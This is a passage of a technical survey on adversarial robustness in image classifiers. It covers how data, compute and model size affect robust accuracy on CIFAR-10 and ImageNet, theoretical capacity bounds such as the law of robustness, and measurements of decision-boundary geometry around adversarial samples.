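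One example is enough for high clean accuracy if $\sigma$ is at most a small multiple of $d^{1/4}$. At that noise level, the number of examples needed for robustness grows as $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$.

With $d=10{,}000$, $\sigma=5$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$, one training example gives over 99.9% clean accuracy but almost no robust accuracy. Ten examples give about 99.6% robust accuracy.

Schmidt and colleagues also proved that no other learning algorithm can do much better, since the number of training samples required grows at least as fast as $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$. Limited capacity doesn't cause this requirement, because the best robust classifier in the example is linear. Real images are not two Gaussian clouds, so we can't use the theorem to calculate how many images CIFAR-10 needs, but it shows that a network with enough capacity can still fail for lack of data.

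### More compute with a fixed amount of data

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 WideResNets on CIFAR-10, with 36 to 266 million parameters. They also varied the loss, the number of attack steps, the length of training and the activation function, and added a million generated images in some runs. They then sorted the runs into 19 groups by the number of arithmetic operations used in training, $C$, and fitted a curve to the best AutoAttack accuracy in each group:

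$$\text{accuracy} \propto C^{0.01}.$$

Under this formula, ten times as much compute multiplies accuracy by only 1.023, which would raise 60% to 61.4%. Going from 60% to 70% would take about five million times as much compute.

The second figure is very unreliable because Debenedetti and colleagues give the exponent to only one significant digit. An exponent of 0.015 would reduce the factor to about 29,000, and one of 0.005 would increase it to more than 20 trillion. The formula also has no ceiling, so it must eventually fail. It is safe to conclude only that returns were small over the hundredfold range of compute they tested.

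Small differences in training affected robust accuracy more than compute did. Debenedetti and colleagues tried to reproduce a published WideResNet-70-16 with 63.58% robust accuracy, but their version reached only 59.92% despite careful checking. By their formula, closing that gap with compute alone would take nearly 400 times as much.

The experiment by Debenedetti and colleagues also limited what compute could achieve, because no run had more than a million generated images. The extra compute went into larger networks, stronger training attacks and more passes over the same data. The researchers found that network size mattered more, and the choice of loss less, when the generated images were included. They suggested looking for better ways to generate and use extra data in future work.

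### A scaling law with size, data and image quality

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) increased the amount of training data along with the size of the network. They trained WideResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images. With rare exceptions, each run used every image only once, so longer training required more images.

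Their images came from seven versions of three image generators. They measured quality by FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is zero when these match. The worst images had an FID of 35.5 and the best 1.65. Their main formula for the loss, slightly rearranged, is

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B\,(1+F)^{\zeta}}{D^{\beta}} + E\,(1+F)^{\eta}.$$

Here $L$ is the TRADES loss on test images under a 40-step PGD attack, so it combines clean and robust performance. $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training images and $F$ is the FID. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second as the data grows. The last term is a minimum loss that a larger network or more data can't reduce, but better images can.

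Bartoldson and colleagues first fitted $A$, $B$, $E$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 40 runs with the best generator (eight network sizes and five amounts of data). They then kept these constants fixed and used three other generators to fit $\zeta$ and $\eta$. The formula accurately predicted the losses for two further generators not used in the fit. It failed for the worst generator, where networks overfitted to the flaws in the images, so they needed a more complicated formula to cover all seven generators.

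### The best network size for a training budget

Training takes about $C = 7822\,ND$ operations. The constant is large because each filter weight acts at many positions in the image and every training image goes through a ten-step attack. For a fixed budget, a larger network therefore means fewer training images. Writing $B'$ for $B(1+F)^\zeta$, the loss is lowest when

$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B'}{D^{\beta}}.$$

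At this point, 1% more parameters would lower the loss by the same amount as 1% more images. Combining the two equations gives the compute-optimal size and amount of data:

$$N^* \propto C^{\,\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}, \qquad D^* \propto C^{\,\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)}.$$

With good images, the exponents were about 0.48 for network size and 0.52 for the number of images. A budget a hundred times larger should therefore go to a network about nine times as large and about eleven times as many images. With the worst images, a simpler fit gave exponents of 0.73 and 0.27, so most of the extra budget should go to the network, because more bad images add little.

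By this standard, the record model of 2023, a WideResNet-70-16 with 267 million parameters, was too large for the compute used to train it. It processed about 100 million images in training and reached 70.69% accuracy under AutoAttack. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of compute to train a WideResNet-82-8, which has 79 million parameters. By their formula for operations, this was enough to train the network on about 340 million images. It reached 71.59%.

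The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the smaller network was also trained on more distinct images of slightly better quality. However, robust accuracy fell as size increased among the networks that Bartoldson and colleagues trained at this budget, which supports their explanation. The exact size isn't critical, since a network half the optimal size needs only about 10% more compute to reach the same loss.

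Their best model, WideResNet-94-16, trained on 500 million samples and reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.68% clean accuracy. It has roughly 365 million parameters, judging by the sizes of the slightly shallower versions, so training it took about seven times as much compute as training WideResNet-82-8, for a gain of 2.1 points in robust accuracy. Debenedetti and colleagues' formula would predict a gain of about 1.4 points for the same increase in compute. The two papers therefore broadly agree that extra compute improves robust accuracy only slightly at this level, though they differ more on how to allocate it.

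### The predicted ceiling and the test on people

With perfect images and unlimited parameters and data, only the loss floor $E$ remains in the formula. Bartoldson and colleagues converted this loss into a robust accuracy of about 90%. They estimate that even getting close to this accuracy would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end GPUs.

To find out why there might be a ceiling, they looked at the 2,629 test images that their best model misclassified under AutoAttack. Three team members and GPT-4 classified the attacked versions, and the three people then classified the originals. On average, the people's accuracy was about 25 percentage points lower on the attacked images.

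If people would classify the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted ceiling. This implies that people correctly classified about 64% of the 2,629 attacked images and about 89% of the originals. Roughly a third of their errors would therefore have occurred without an attack, probably because some CIFAR-10 images are hard to recognise at 32 by 32 pixels.

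Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four classifiers labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. For about 39% of these, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. In one example, people no longer recognised a horse after the attack. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

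Perturbations within a pixel limit of 8/255 sometimes change an image's true class, which adversarial perturbations are supposed to leave unchanged. For about 7% of the test set, an error under attack may result from this change rather than from a flaw in the network, and increasing capacity should not be expected to fix it.

The close match between the human score and the predicted ceiling is weaker evidence. The human score comes from three people who all worked on the research. The attacks were designed to fool one network, and a more robust network would face different perturbations. The ceiling is an extrapolation far beyond the largest training run, based only on WideResNets trained with one method.

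### The CIFAR-10 record in 2025 and 2026

In April 2026, RobustBench still ranked WideResNet-94-16 first on CIFAR-10, at 73.71%. In second place was the same network with MeanSparse, an operator that suppresses small variations in the network's internal features. This version scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to the operator reduces that to 73.10%, below the original network. MeanSparse also raises the measured accuracy of the redesigned WideResNet-70-16 by Peng and colleagues from 71.07% to 72.08%, but an adapted attack reduces it to 68.94%, so both gains look like gradient masking.

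A vision transformer has since scored higher than any convolutional network on the leaderboard. In 2025, Wu, Song and colleagues reported 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack for ViT-L/2, which has 302 million parameters, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. Its training used about as many samples as that of WideResNet-94-16, but only 50 million distinct generated images instead of 300 million. The April 2026 RobustBench table does not include ViT-L/2.

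Wu, Song and colleagues also tested size and training length separately. An epoch here is 50,000 training samples.

| Network | Parameters | Epochs | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/2 | 85M | 2,000 | 71.31% |
| ViT-L/2 | 302M | 2,000 | 72.17% |
| ViT-B/2 | 85M | 6,000 | 72.52% |
| ViT-L/2 | 302M | 10,000 | 74.97% |

Making the network 3.5 times larger added 0.9 percentage points of robust accuracy, while training the smaller network three times as long added 1.2. The larger network gained another 2.8 points from five times as much training. These results come from the final version of each network, without early stopping, so robust overfitting was evidently not a serious problem with 50 million generated images.

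The architecture helped as well. After 2,000 epochs, ViT-B/2 had 0.6 points higher robust accuracy than the 2023 record model, with about a third of the parameters and little more than half the computation per image. The transformers used a different optimiser, but training a WideResNet-28-10 with the same optimiser added only 0.1 points, so the optimiser alone doesn't explain the difference.

### How much came from size, data and method

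RobustBench lists several networks that differ mainly in size or data, so we can roughly separate the sources of progress since Madry et al. Their wide network, which the leaderboard classes as a WideResNet-34-10, scores 44.04% under AutoAttack. The best network of that type trained without extra images scores 58.04%, so better training methods added about 14 points at a fixed size. Early stopping probably accounts for a large part of this gain, since the early-stopped network by Rice and colleagues, which is twice as wide, scores 53.42% with ordinary adversarial training.

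The next table compares three training recipes from the leaderboard, each at two or three network sizes. In the 2023 recipe, the smaller network trained on 20 million generated images and the larger one on 50 million.

| Recipe | Generated images | ResNet-18 (11M parameters) | WideResNet-28-10 (36M) | WideResNet-70-16 (267M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1 million | 56.7% | 60.7% | 64.2% |
| 2021 | 100 million | 58.5% | 63.4% | 66.1% |
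| 2023 | 20 or 50 million | – | 67.3% | 70.7% |

Data made the largest difference here. The best WideResNet-70-16 on the leaderboard trained without extra images scores 57.6%, 13 points less than the 2023 version. Image quality mattered more than quantity, since the 2023 recipe used half as many images as the 100-million-image recipe and scored 4.6 points higher.

Increasing model size from WideResNet-28-10 to WideResNet-70-16 added less, about 3 points of robust accuracy. As in Peng and colleagues' comparison, the gain was smaller without generated images. In a 2022 recipe that didn't use them, going from WideResNet-34-10 to WideResNet-70-16 added 1.4 points. These contributions can't be added together, because newer recipes often changed the training method and the data at the same time.

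### The ImageNet record

The top ImageNet model on RobustBench is also a transformer. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists it as a Swin-L with MeanSparse, with 62.12% accuracy under AutoAttack at a perturbation limit of 4/255. The true figure is probably lower, because adapted attacks reduced the accuracy of MeanSparse models on CIFAR-10. Bunzel also notes that the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so the rankings no longer reflect the best published results.

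*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports a much higher ImageNet result. Its ViT-g transformer has a billion parameters and reached 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at the same limit, 11.4 points above the previous record. Earlier adversarially trained models had at most about 200 million parameters, and most used the 1.3 million ImageNet training images. ViT-g trained on more than a billion images from the web.

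A training method that needs less compute made this scale practical. Wang and colleagues did most of the training on images shrunk to 112 by 112 pixels, with a one-step attack, and finished with a short period at full resolution and a three-step attack. In a test with a smaller transformer, shrinking the images cut the compute by 75% and lowered robust accuracy under PGD from 54.5% to 52.5%. Without the final stage, robust accuracy was 39.3%. The 11.4-point gain reflects a larger network, far more data and a new training schedule combined, so it doesn't show how much the extra parameters contributed.

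## Mathematical results on the parameters that robustness requires

As the pruned MNIST networks showed, a failed training run can't prove that no small robust network exists, because a better method might find one. Ruling out small networks requires a theorem, and the theorems so far cover only invented tasks, worst-case sets of points, or data with special statistical properties. Their relevance to image classifiers therefore depends on how closely each setting resembles real images.

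### A task that defeats every linear classifier

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, constructed a task on which a linear classifier can be accurate but not robust, while a slightly more complex classifier is both accurate and robust. The label $y$ is 1 or −1. Each of the input's $d$ coordinates independently equals $y$ with probability 0.51 and $-y$ with probability 0.49. The attacker may change every coordinate by up to 0.5.

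A linear classifier can add up the coordinates and use the sign of the total as its prediction. With 40,000 coordinates, the total favors the correct class by 800 on average (0.02 per coordinate), with a standard deviation of about 200, so the classifier is wrong about three times in 100,000. But the attacker can shift the total by 20,000, which is more than enough to reverse its sign.

Nakkiran proved that every linear classifier, whatever its weights, has a robust error above a fixed constant that doesn't depend on the number of coordinates. A classifier that uses a single coordinate is only 51% accurate, but it keeps that accuracy under attack because a change of 0.5 can't flip the sign of 1 or −1. Using more coordinates improves clean accuracy but makes the classifier easier to attack.

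The robust classifier rounds each coordinate to 1 or −1 before adding them up. Rounding undoes every allowed perturbation, so robust accuracy equals clean accuracy. Nakkiran concluded that the limits of the classifiers we use can cause a trade-off between accuracy and robustness even when the task doesn't require one. In Schmidt and colleagues' Gaussian example, by contrast, a linear classifier could be robust, and the only obstacle was too little data.

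Rounding adds little complexity, but much like the thresholds in the robust MNIST model, it works only because the inputs are binary. Nakkiran therefore gave a second construction with a far larger gap. The input is a string of bits plus one faint coordinate that reveals the label. The label is also a function of the bits, but that function is so hard that no program running in less than exponential time predicts it noticeably better than guessing. A simple classifier can read the faint coordinate, but an attacker can erase it, so a robust classifier has to compute the hard function. The construction proves that an exponential gap is possible, but Nakkiran considers such data unlikely to occur in nature, so the proof gives no reason to expect such a gap for photographs.

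### Robustly fitting any set of points

Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, measured capacity by VC dimension. The VC dimension of a class of classifiers is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For straight lines in the plane it is 3, because lines can produce all eight labellings of three points that aren't in a row, but no set of four points allows all sixteen.

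Gao and colleagues proved that a class of classifiers must have VC dimension at least of order $nd$ to robustly fit any $n$ points in $d$ dimensions, with any labels, when the points are more than $2\delta$ apart in Euclidean distance. A robust fit means that a classifier in the class gives the right label throughout the ball of radius $\delta$ around each point. A four-layer network with a number of parameters proportional to $n$ can fit the points alone, and its VC dimension is much smaller, at most of order $n\log n$.

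The factor $d$ arises because a small patch of a ball's surface is almost flat, and a flat surface can split $d$ suitably placed points into any two groups. Suppose $d$ such points form a cluster much smaller than $\delta$. For any labelling of the cluster, one ball of radius $\delta$ can cover the points with one label, and a second ball that doesn't overlap it can cover the rest. A robust classifier must give a single label throughout each ball, so it labels the whole cluster correctly. With $n$ balls we can do this for $n/2$ clusters placed far apart, so the class of classifiers can label $nd/2$ points in every possible way.

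The VC dimension of a ReLU network depends on both its parameter count and its depth. With $W$ parameters in $H$ layers, it lies between about $HW\log(W/H)$ and $HW\log W$. At a fixed depth, robust fitting therefore takes about $d$ times as many parameters as ordinary fitting, ignoring logarithms. But a deeper network can reach the same VC dimension with fewer parameters, so the theorem doesn't rule out a very deep robust network with only about $\sqrt{nd}$ parameters.

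### Two objections to the capacity argument

Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) showed in *How Benign is Benign Overfitting?* that a boundary with more pieces can belong to a class of lower VC dimension. In their example, straight lines fit the data but are vulnerable to attack, while classifiers from the class of lower VC dimension are robust.

A complicated decision boundary doesn't prove high capacity, because a class of such boundaries can have a low VC dimension. For example, the class formed by sliding a fixed zigzag with a thousand corners up and down the plane has VC dimension 1, compared with 3 for straight lines. As the zigzag rises, whichever of two points is higher relative to it always changes sides last, so one of the four ways to label the points is impossible. However, this works only if we know the right zigzag in advance. A network that has to learn the position of every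 corner from data needs a much richer class.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the gaps between classes in real image datasets. Any two CIFAR-10 training images from different classes differ by at least 0.21 in some pixel value. Changing each pixel value by up to 8/255 could make two images identical only if they differed by no more than 0.063 in every pixel value. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest training image is therefore perfectly robust on the training set at this limit. If all images of different classes are this far apart, a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists for unseen images too.

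The wide gaps weaken the case for applying Gao and colleagues' bound to photographs. The cluster argument applies only when balls of different classes nearly touch, and CIFAR-10 images of different classes aren't that close together, at least in the pixel norm.

Yang and colleagues' nearest-image classifier has to store all 50,000 training images, or 154 million numbers, and it misclassifies many unseen images, so their result doesn't show that a small network is enough. The result is a better objection to the idea that accuracy and robustness inevitably conflict than to the idea that robustness requires capacity.

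### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a bound for randomly drawn data instead of the worst case. They treat a model as robust if its Lipschitz constant $L$ is small, meaning that its output changes slowly as the input changes. The model predicts a number $y$ between −1 and 1 from $d$ input values. Their theorem has four main assumptions:

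- **Label noise.** Even the best possible predictor has an average squared error of $\sigma^2 > 0$. If the true labels are 1 and −1 and a tenth of them are flipped at random, $\sigma^2$ is 0.36.
- **A smooth family of models.** The model has $p$ parameters of moderate size, and a small change in the parameters causes only a small change in the output.
- **Isoperimetric inputs.** Any bounded function $f$ with Lipschitz constant $L$ takes nearly the same value at almost all inputs. For some constant $c$,

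$$\Pr\big(|f(x)-\mathbb{E}f|\ge t\big)\le 2\exp\Big(-\frac{d\,t^2}{2cL^2}\Big).$$

- **Fitting below the noise level.** The model's average squared error on its $n$ training examples is at most $\sigma^2-\eta$, for some $\eta>0$.

Under these assumptions, with high probability and ignoring logarithms,

$$L \gtrsim \eta\,\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

Keeping $L$ at a constant size therefore takes about $nd$ parameters, while about $n$ are enough to fit the data at all.

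The proof compares how hard it is for one smooth function to match the noise with how many functions the model can choose from:

1. To get below the noise level, the model must partly reproduce the random errors in the labels. Its outputs must have a correlation with those errors of order $\eta$.
2. Take a single function chosen before anyone sees the data. By isoperimetry, its outputs vary by only about $L/\sqrt d$. Averaged over $n$ examples, its correlation with the noise is typically about $L/\sqrt{nd}$, and the chance that it reaches $\eta$ is roughly $e^{-\eta^2nd/L^2}$.
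3. A fine grid over $p$ parameters contains about $e^p$ different functions, ignoring logarithms.
4. One of these functions is likely to reach $\eta$ only if there are enough of them to make up for the small chance, so $p$ must be at least about $\eta^2nd/L^2$. Solving for $L$ gives the law.

The dimension appears because a smooth function of many inputs is almost constant over typical data. Matching the noise therefore requires either a steeper function or a much larger set of candidate functions.

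Some later papers relax the assumptions about the model. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) covers two-layer networks with weights of any size. A two-layer network with $k$ hidden units has about $kd$ parameters, so the bound becomes $\sqrt{n/k}$. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) describes an extension to sparse networks by Kumar, Luo and Sellke, who count both the remaining weights and the information about which weights were removed. A pruned network may therefore have more effective parameters than remaining weights.

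### The bound for CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 has $n = 50{,}000$ training images of $d = 3{,}072$ numbers each, so $nd$ is about 154 million. Quadrupling the number of parameters $p$ halves the factor $\sqrt{nd/p}$, and therefore the bound. The factor is 3.7 for a ResNet-18 with 11 million parameters, 1.8 for a WideResNet-34-10 with 46 million, and 0.8 for a WideResNet-70-16 with 267 million.

These figures are useful only for comparing sizes, because the law includes an unspecified constant. In Peter's explicit version, the constant is 1/512, and the logarithmic factor multiplies the parameter count by at least 3.8. For inputs from a Gaussian distribution with typical length 1, the lower bound on $L$ for WideResNet-34-10 is therefore at most 0.002. But two such inputs are typically about 1.4 apart, so any function that outputs 1 at one of them and −1 at the other has an $L$ of at least about 1.4.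 The proven constant is probably far from the best possible, but the theorem currently gives no useful minimum size for a CIFAR-10 network.

The law may not apply to the most robust networks. Madry et al.'s wide network classified every training image correctly under attack, so it could have fitted some label noise. Bartoldson and colleagues, however, rarely repeated a training image, and a network trained on each image only once has little opportunity to memorise its label. If the law did apply to 100 million generated images, $nd$ would be about 307 billion, roughly a thousand times the number of parameters in the largest networks they trained.

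A small Lipschitz constant $L$ guarantees robustness, because an input with output $f(x)$ must be at least $|f(x)|/L$ from the boundary. But a robust model can have a large Lipschitz constant if it is flat around every image and changes steeply in the empty space between them. The law limits how smooth a small network can be, which doesn't by itself limit robust accuracy.

### Effective dimension

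The law is convincing for images only if they are isoperimetric in something like 3,072 dimensions, which seems unlikely. If CIFAR-10 images are scaled so that their typical Euclidean length is 1, isoperimetry requires any function with $L=1$ to vary by only about $1/\sqrt{3072}$, or 0.018, between typical images. Overall brightness, suitably scaled, is one such function, and it varies much more than that. Bubeck and Sellke also allow mixtures of isoperimetric groups, such as dark and bright images, but photographs differ in many other ways that involve many pixels at once.

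If images vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixels, $d$ should be the number of those ways, called the effective dimension. Nobody knows its value for CIFAR-10. If it were 30, $nd$ would fall from 154 million to 1.5 million, which is less than the number of parameters in a ResNet-18. The law would then not explain why a WideResNet-70-16 is more robust than a WideResNet-28-10.

MNIST also suggests that the full pixel count is a poor guide to how many parameters robustness requires. With 60,000 training images of 784 pixels, $nd$ is 47 million, but the smallest pruned network was robust with fewer than 14,000 parameters. This doesn't contradict the law, because a network can have high robust accuracy when the change to each pixel is limited without having a small Euclidean Lipschitz constant or fitting the training data below the noise level.

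Without isoperimetry, the bound can be much weaker. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022) proved in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* that for any distribution of data within a bounded region, the Lipschitz constant is at least of order $\sqrt{n/p}$. This bound lacks the factor $d$, so it does not imply that smooth fitting takes $d$ times as many parameters.

Peter studied an intermediate case, in which large deviations are more common than isoperimetry allows but still exponentially rare, as when an input's coordinates come independently from a Laplace distribution. The original bound still holds if $p$, multiplied by the logarithmic factor, is at most about $61n$, which for CIFAR-10 means fewer than 800,000 parameters. For larger networks, Peter's bound falls in proportion to $1/p$ instead of $1/\sqrt p$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it stops being restrictive at about $n\sqrt d$ parameters,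 or 2.8 million for CIFAR-10. Peter also constructed data for which this weaker bound is the best possible, though only at enormous parameter counts.

A low effective dimension also limits robustness, and extra parameters can't remove this limit. Wu, Huang and Zhang also proved that any function that fits the data below the noise level has a Lipschitz constant of at least order $n^{1/d}$. When many points lie in a low-dimensional space, some are close together but have different noisy labels, so the function must be steep between them. For CIFAR-10, $n^{1/d}$ is 1.004 if $d$ is 3,072, but about 3 if $d$ is 10.

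### A law for classifiers

The Lipschitz constant is an awkward measure for classifiers because rescaling the scores changes it without moving the decision boundary. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with the average Euclidean distance from an input to the boundary, called class stability, $S$.

Their main theorem covers a finite set of two-class classifiers on isoperimetric data. Here $p$ is the natural logarithm of the number of classifiers, and it must be at least $n$. Every classifier in the set must have a true error rate of at least some $R^*>0$, which takes the place of label noise. If a classifier's error on a large enough training set is at most $R^*-\eta$, then with high probability

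$$S < \max\left\{\frac{3K}{\eta}\sqrt{\frac{c\,p}{nd}},\;\sqrt{\frac{8c}{d}\log\frac{6K}{\eta}}\right\},$$

where $K$ is a constant. Once the first term is the larger one, quadrupling $p$ doubles the average distance that the theorem allows. A large average distance again requires $p$ of order $nd$.

The restriction to finite sets still allows networks stored in 32-bit numbers. Each parameter then has at most $2^{32}$ values, so $p$ is at most about 22 times the parameter count. For networks with continuous parameters, von Berg and colleagues bound a different quantity, the average gap between the scores divided by the Lipschitz constant. This ratio is never larger than the average distance to the boundary, so an upper bound on the ratio doesn't limit the distance.

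In their experiments, von Berg and colleagues used standard training to make networks fit at least 99% of the training images. They then estimated the distance to the decision boundary by increasing the size of an attack until the prediction changed. For fully connected networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with widths from 128 to 2,048, the average distance grew with width and then levelled off. Convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 showed a similar trend.

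This fits the theorem but doesn't test its formula. An attack can only overestimate the distance to the boundary, so gradient masking could inflate the result. The average also includes images that the network misclassified before any attack, which matters because the fully connected CIFAR-10 networks had a test accuracy of only about 50%.

### Smoothness and robust generalisation

Bubeck and Sellke left open how their law relates to robust generalisation, meaning whether low robust error on the training set carries over to new data. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) studies this for functions with Lipschitz constant $L$, squared loss and Euclidean perturbations of size up to $\rho$.

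An attacker can change the output of such a function by at most $L\rho$. Suppose the noise level is 0.25, the clean training error is 0.09 and $L\rho$ is 0.1. The square root of the training error is 0.3, and an attack can raise it to at most 0.4, so the robust training error is at most 0.16. The robust test error can't be below the noise level, so a smooth function that fits noise this closely has a gap of at least 0.09 between its robust training error and its robust test error.

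More and colleagues used this gap to derive lower bounds on $L$. The bound for all Lipschitz functions was again of order $n^{1/d}$, while the bound for functions with low robust error also depended on $\rho$. This dependence comes from the method of proof, because functions with low robust error also fit the clean data below the noise level and must therefore still satisfy the $n^{1/d}$ bound.

None of these bounds includes the number of parameters. More and colleagues say that it appears only with further assumptions, such as isoperimetry. Their work connects fitting noise to poor robust generalisation but doesn't show that larger networks generalise better under attack.

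### Why enough parameters may not be enough

A network with $nd$ parameters can still represent a very steep function, so robustness also depends on the architecture and the training method. Peter and von Berg et al. both cite a 2023 result by Bombari et al. that shows this for two simplified models of wide networks. The random features model, which trains only the last layer, stayed sensitive to small input changes at every size. The other model, which approximates training all layers, became robust once $p$ reached about $nd$, provided it used a suitable activation function.

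Gao and colleagues proved that if a fully connected network is wide enough, adversarial training brings its loss under the training attack to within a small margin of the lowest robust loss available near its starting weights. The required width is far beyond what is used in practice. It is at least of order $d^2$, where $d$ is the input dimension, or about 9 million units per layer for CIFAR-10, and it also includes a term that grows with the sixteenth power of the depth. The guarantee covers only training images, which the wide CIFAR-10 networks already fitted even though they failed on new ones.

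Extra parameters can also have mixed effects. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, analysed a task in which $d$ hidden Gaussian variables determine the label. A linear classifier receives $p$ noisy features of these variables, and the attacker changes the variables themselves. When $p$ exceeds $d$, the surplus features contain only noise. The attacker can't exploit the weights on these features, so those weights can make the classifier harder to attack.

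Vilucchio and colleagues found that more parameters can improve overall robustness while making some subsets of inputs more vulnerable. They also distinguished attacks that leave the true class score unchanged from those that alter it. This distinction matters for the CIFAR-10 images that people no longer recognise after an attack. The effect of adding parameters can reverse in extremely overparameterised models when the attack leaves the true score unchanged. Their results are exact only for linear classifiers in the limit where $n$, $p$ and $d$ grow in proportion.

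Hou, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, found that overfitting can destroy robustness even in an extremely wide network. They studied regression on noisy data with an idealised network so wide that its weights barely move during standard training. The attacker may shift each test input by a Euclidean distance of up to $r$. If the true function has smoothness $s$, the lowest worst-case error any method can guarantee is of order

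$$r^{2\min(1,s)} + n^{-2s/(2s+d)}.$$

The first term is the error that the attack makes unavoidable, since the true function varies within a distance $r$. The second is the error from having only $n$ examples. Hou and colleagues proved that the network reaches this rate if training stops early. If training continues until the network fits the noisy data exactly, its error under attack grows without limit as the data increases.

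The network is equally wide in both cases, so the damage comes from fitting noise, not from size. This agrees with the $n^{1/d}$ bound, which implies that a function that fits noise in a fixed number of dimensions cannot stay smooth, however many parameters it has. It also resembles the robust overfitting that Rice and colleagues found, although they used adversarial training on images. The law of robustness does not apply to a network whose training stops before it fits the noise, so such a network could in principle be smooth with far fewer than $nd$ parameters.

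## Measurements of the region around adversarial samples

The capacity theorems concern the boundary that a robust network needs. Several groups have separately investigated whether an ordinary network's adversarial samples lie in unusually complex parts of its decision surface. They measured the regions around clean images and adversarial samples, and the results depend heavily on which attack produced the adversarial samples.

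### Pockets, linearity and complex regions

Szegedy and colleagues first explained adversarial samples as rare pockets in the input space that random sampling near an image would almost never find. According to Serban and colleagues, Gu and Rigazio later found that these pockets are fairly large and continuous. This is evidence against the pockets being tiny and isolated, although random sampling in thousands of dimensions can easily miss a large region too.

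Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial samples to excessive linearity, arguing that ReLU networks behave enough like linear functions for tiny pixel changes to add up to a large change in the output. If so, adversarial samples should fill broad, connected regions that an attacker can reach with one step along the gradient. Tanay and Griffin objected that some linear classifiers are not vulnerable, so linearity can't be the whole explanation. They proposed that the decision boundary passes close to the data at a slight tilt, so a short step can cross it.

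The measurements in this section test the complex-region hypothesis. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) states explicitly that adversarial samples arise "inside cones or high curvature regions" of the wrong class, while natural images lie outside them. *Interpreting Adversarial Robustness* (2018) similarly attributes adversarial samples to decision surfaces that are far from smooth around the images.

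*High Dimensional Spaces, Deep Learning and Adversarial Examples* (2018) argues that the true surfaces separating classes of images are too complex for a network to learn, which would make the network's own boundary too simple. Mądry et al.'s drawing illustrates much the same idea, with adversarial samples lying near a boundary that is too simple.

Adversarial samples may not require a complicated decision boundary. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) describes a boundary that runs very close to the natural images and undulates gently, with a shallow dimple around each training image. The dimples can stay shallow because the score changes steeply at right angles to the surface on which natural images lie. A small step can therefore take any of these images across the boundary.

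### What a flat boundary would produce

Closeness to the boundary can easily look like complexity. Take a sample at distance $m$ from a perfectly flat boundary and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel. Only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary matters, and its standard deviation is also $\sigma$, however many pixels there are. The share of noisy copies that change class is

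$$\Phi(-m/\sigma),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This share is 2.3% for a sample at a distance of $2\sigma$ and 42% for one at $0.2\sigma$. The closer sample looks 18 times as unstable, although the boundary is equally flat in both cases.

With a flat boundary, the share can't exceed 50%. A higher share means that the boundary bends around the sample or that other boundaries are nearby.

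*A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* measures 0.7-persistence, the highest noise level at which 70% of noisy copies of a sample keep the same predicted class. Natural images usually had much higher persistence than adversarial samples, but this difference could reflect their distance from the decision boundary rather than the boundary's shape. With a flat boundary, the 0.7-persistence is 1.9 times the distance to the boundary, so any attack that stops just past the boundary will produce samples with low persistence. Dividing the persistence by the distance to the nearest boundary point would be a better test of shape, because the ratio would fall below 1.9 if the sample lay inside a cone.

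### Linear regions between an image and its FGSM sample

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, found a way to count exactly how many linear regions a straight line crosses. Their algorithm, ExactLine, follows the line through the network one layer at a time. Wherever the earlier layers are linear, the input to each ReLU unit changes at a constant rate, so it passes zero at most once. If it goes from $q$ at the start of such a stretch to $r$ at the end, with opposite signs, it passes zero at the fraction

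$$\frac{q}{q-r}$$

of the way along. A new linear region can begin there. In one of their small examples, the input to one unit rises from −1 to 2 and the input to another falls from 4 to −2. They pass zero one third and two thirds of the way along, so the line has three linear pieces.

Sotoudeh and Thakur applied this to the line between a test image and its FGSM version, which the network classified differently from the original. They compared the number of regions per unit length on this line with the number on a line of the same length in a random direction. For one CIFAR-10 picture of a bird, the density was 212.6 in the FGSM direction and 129.5 in a random one.

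The table gives the median ratio of the FGSM density to the random density, with the interquartile range in brackets. DiffAI is a robust training method that computes bounds on the network's output over all allowed perturbations and trains on those bounds.

| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.36 (0.99–1.76) | 1.78 (1.60–2.02) |
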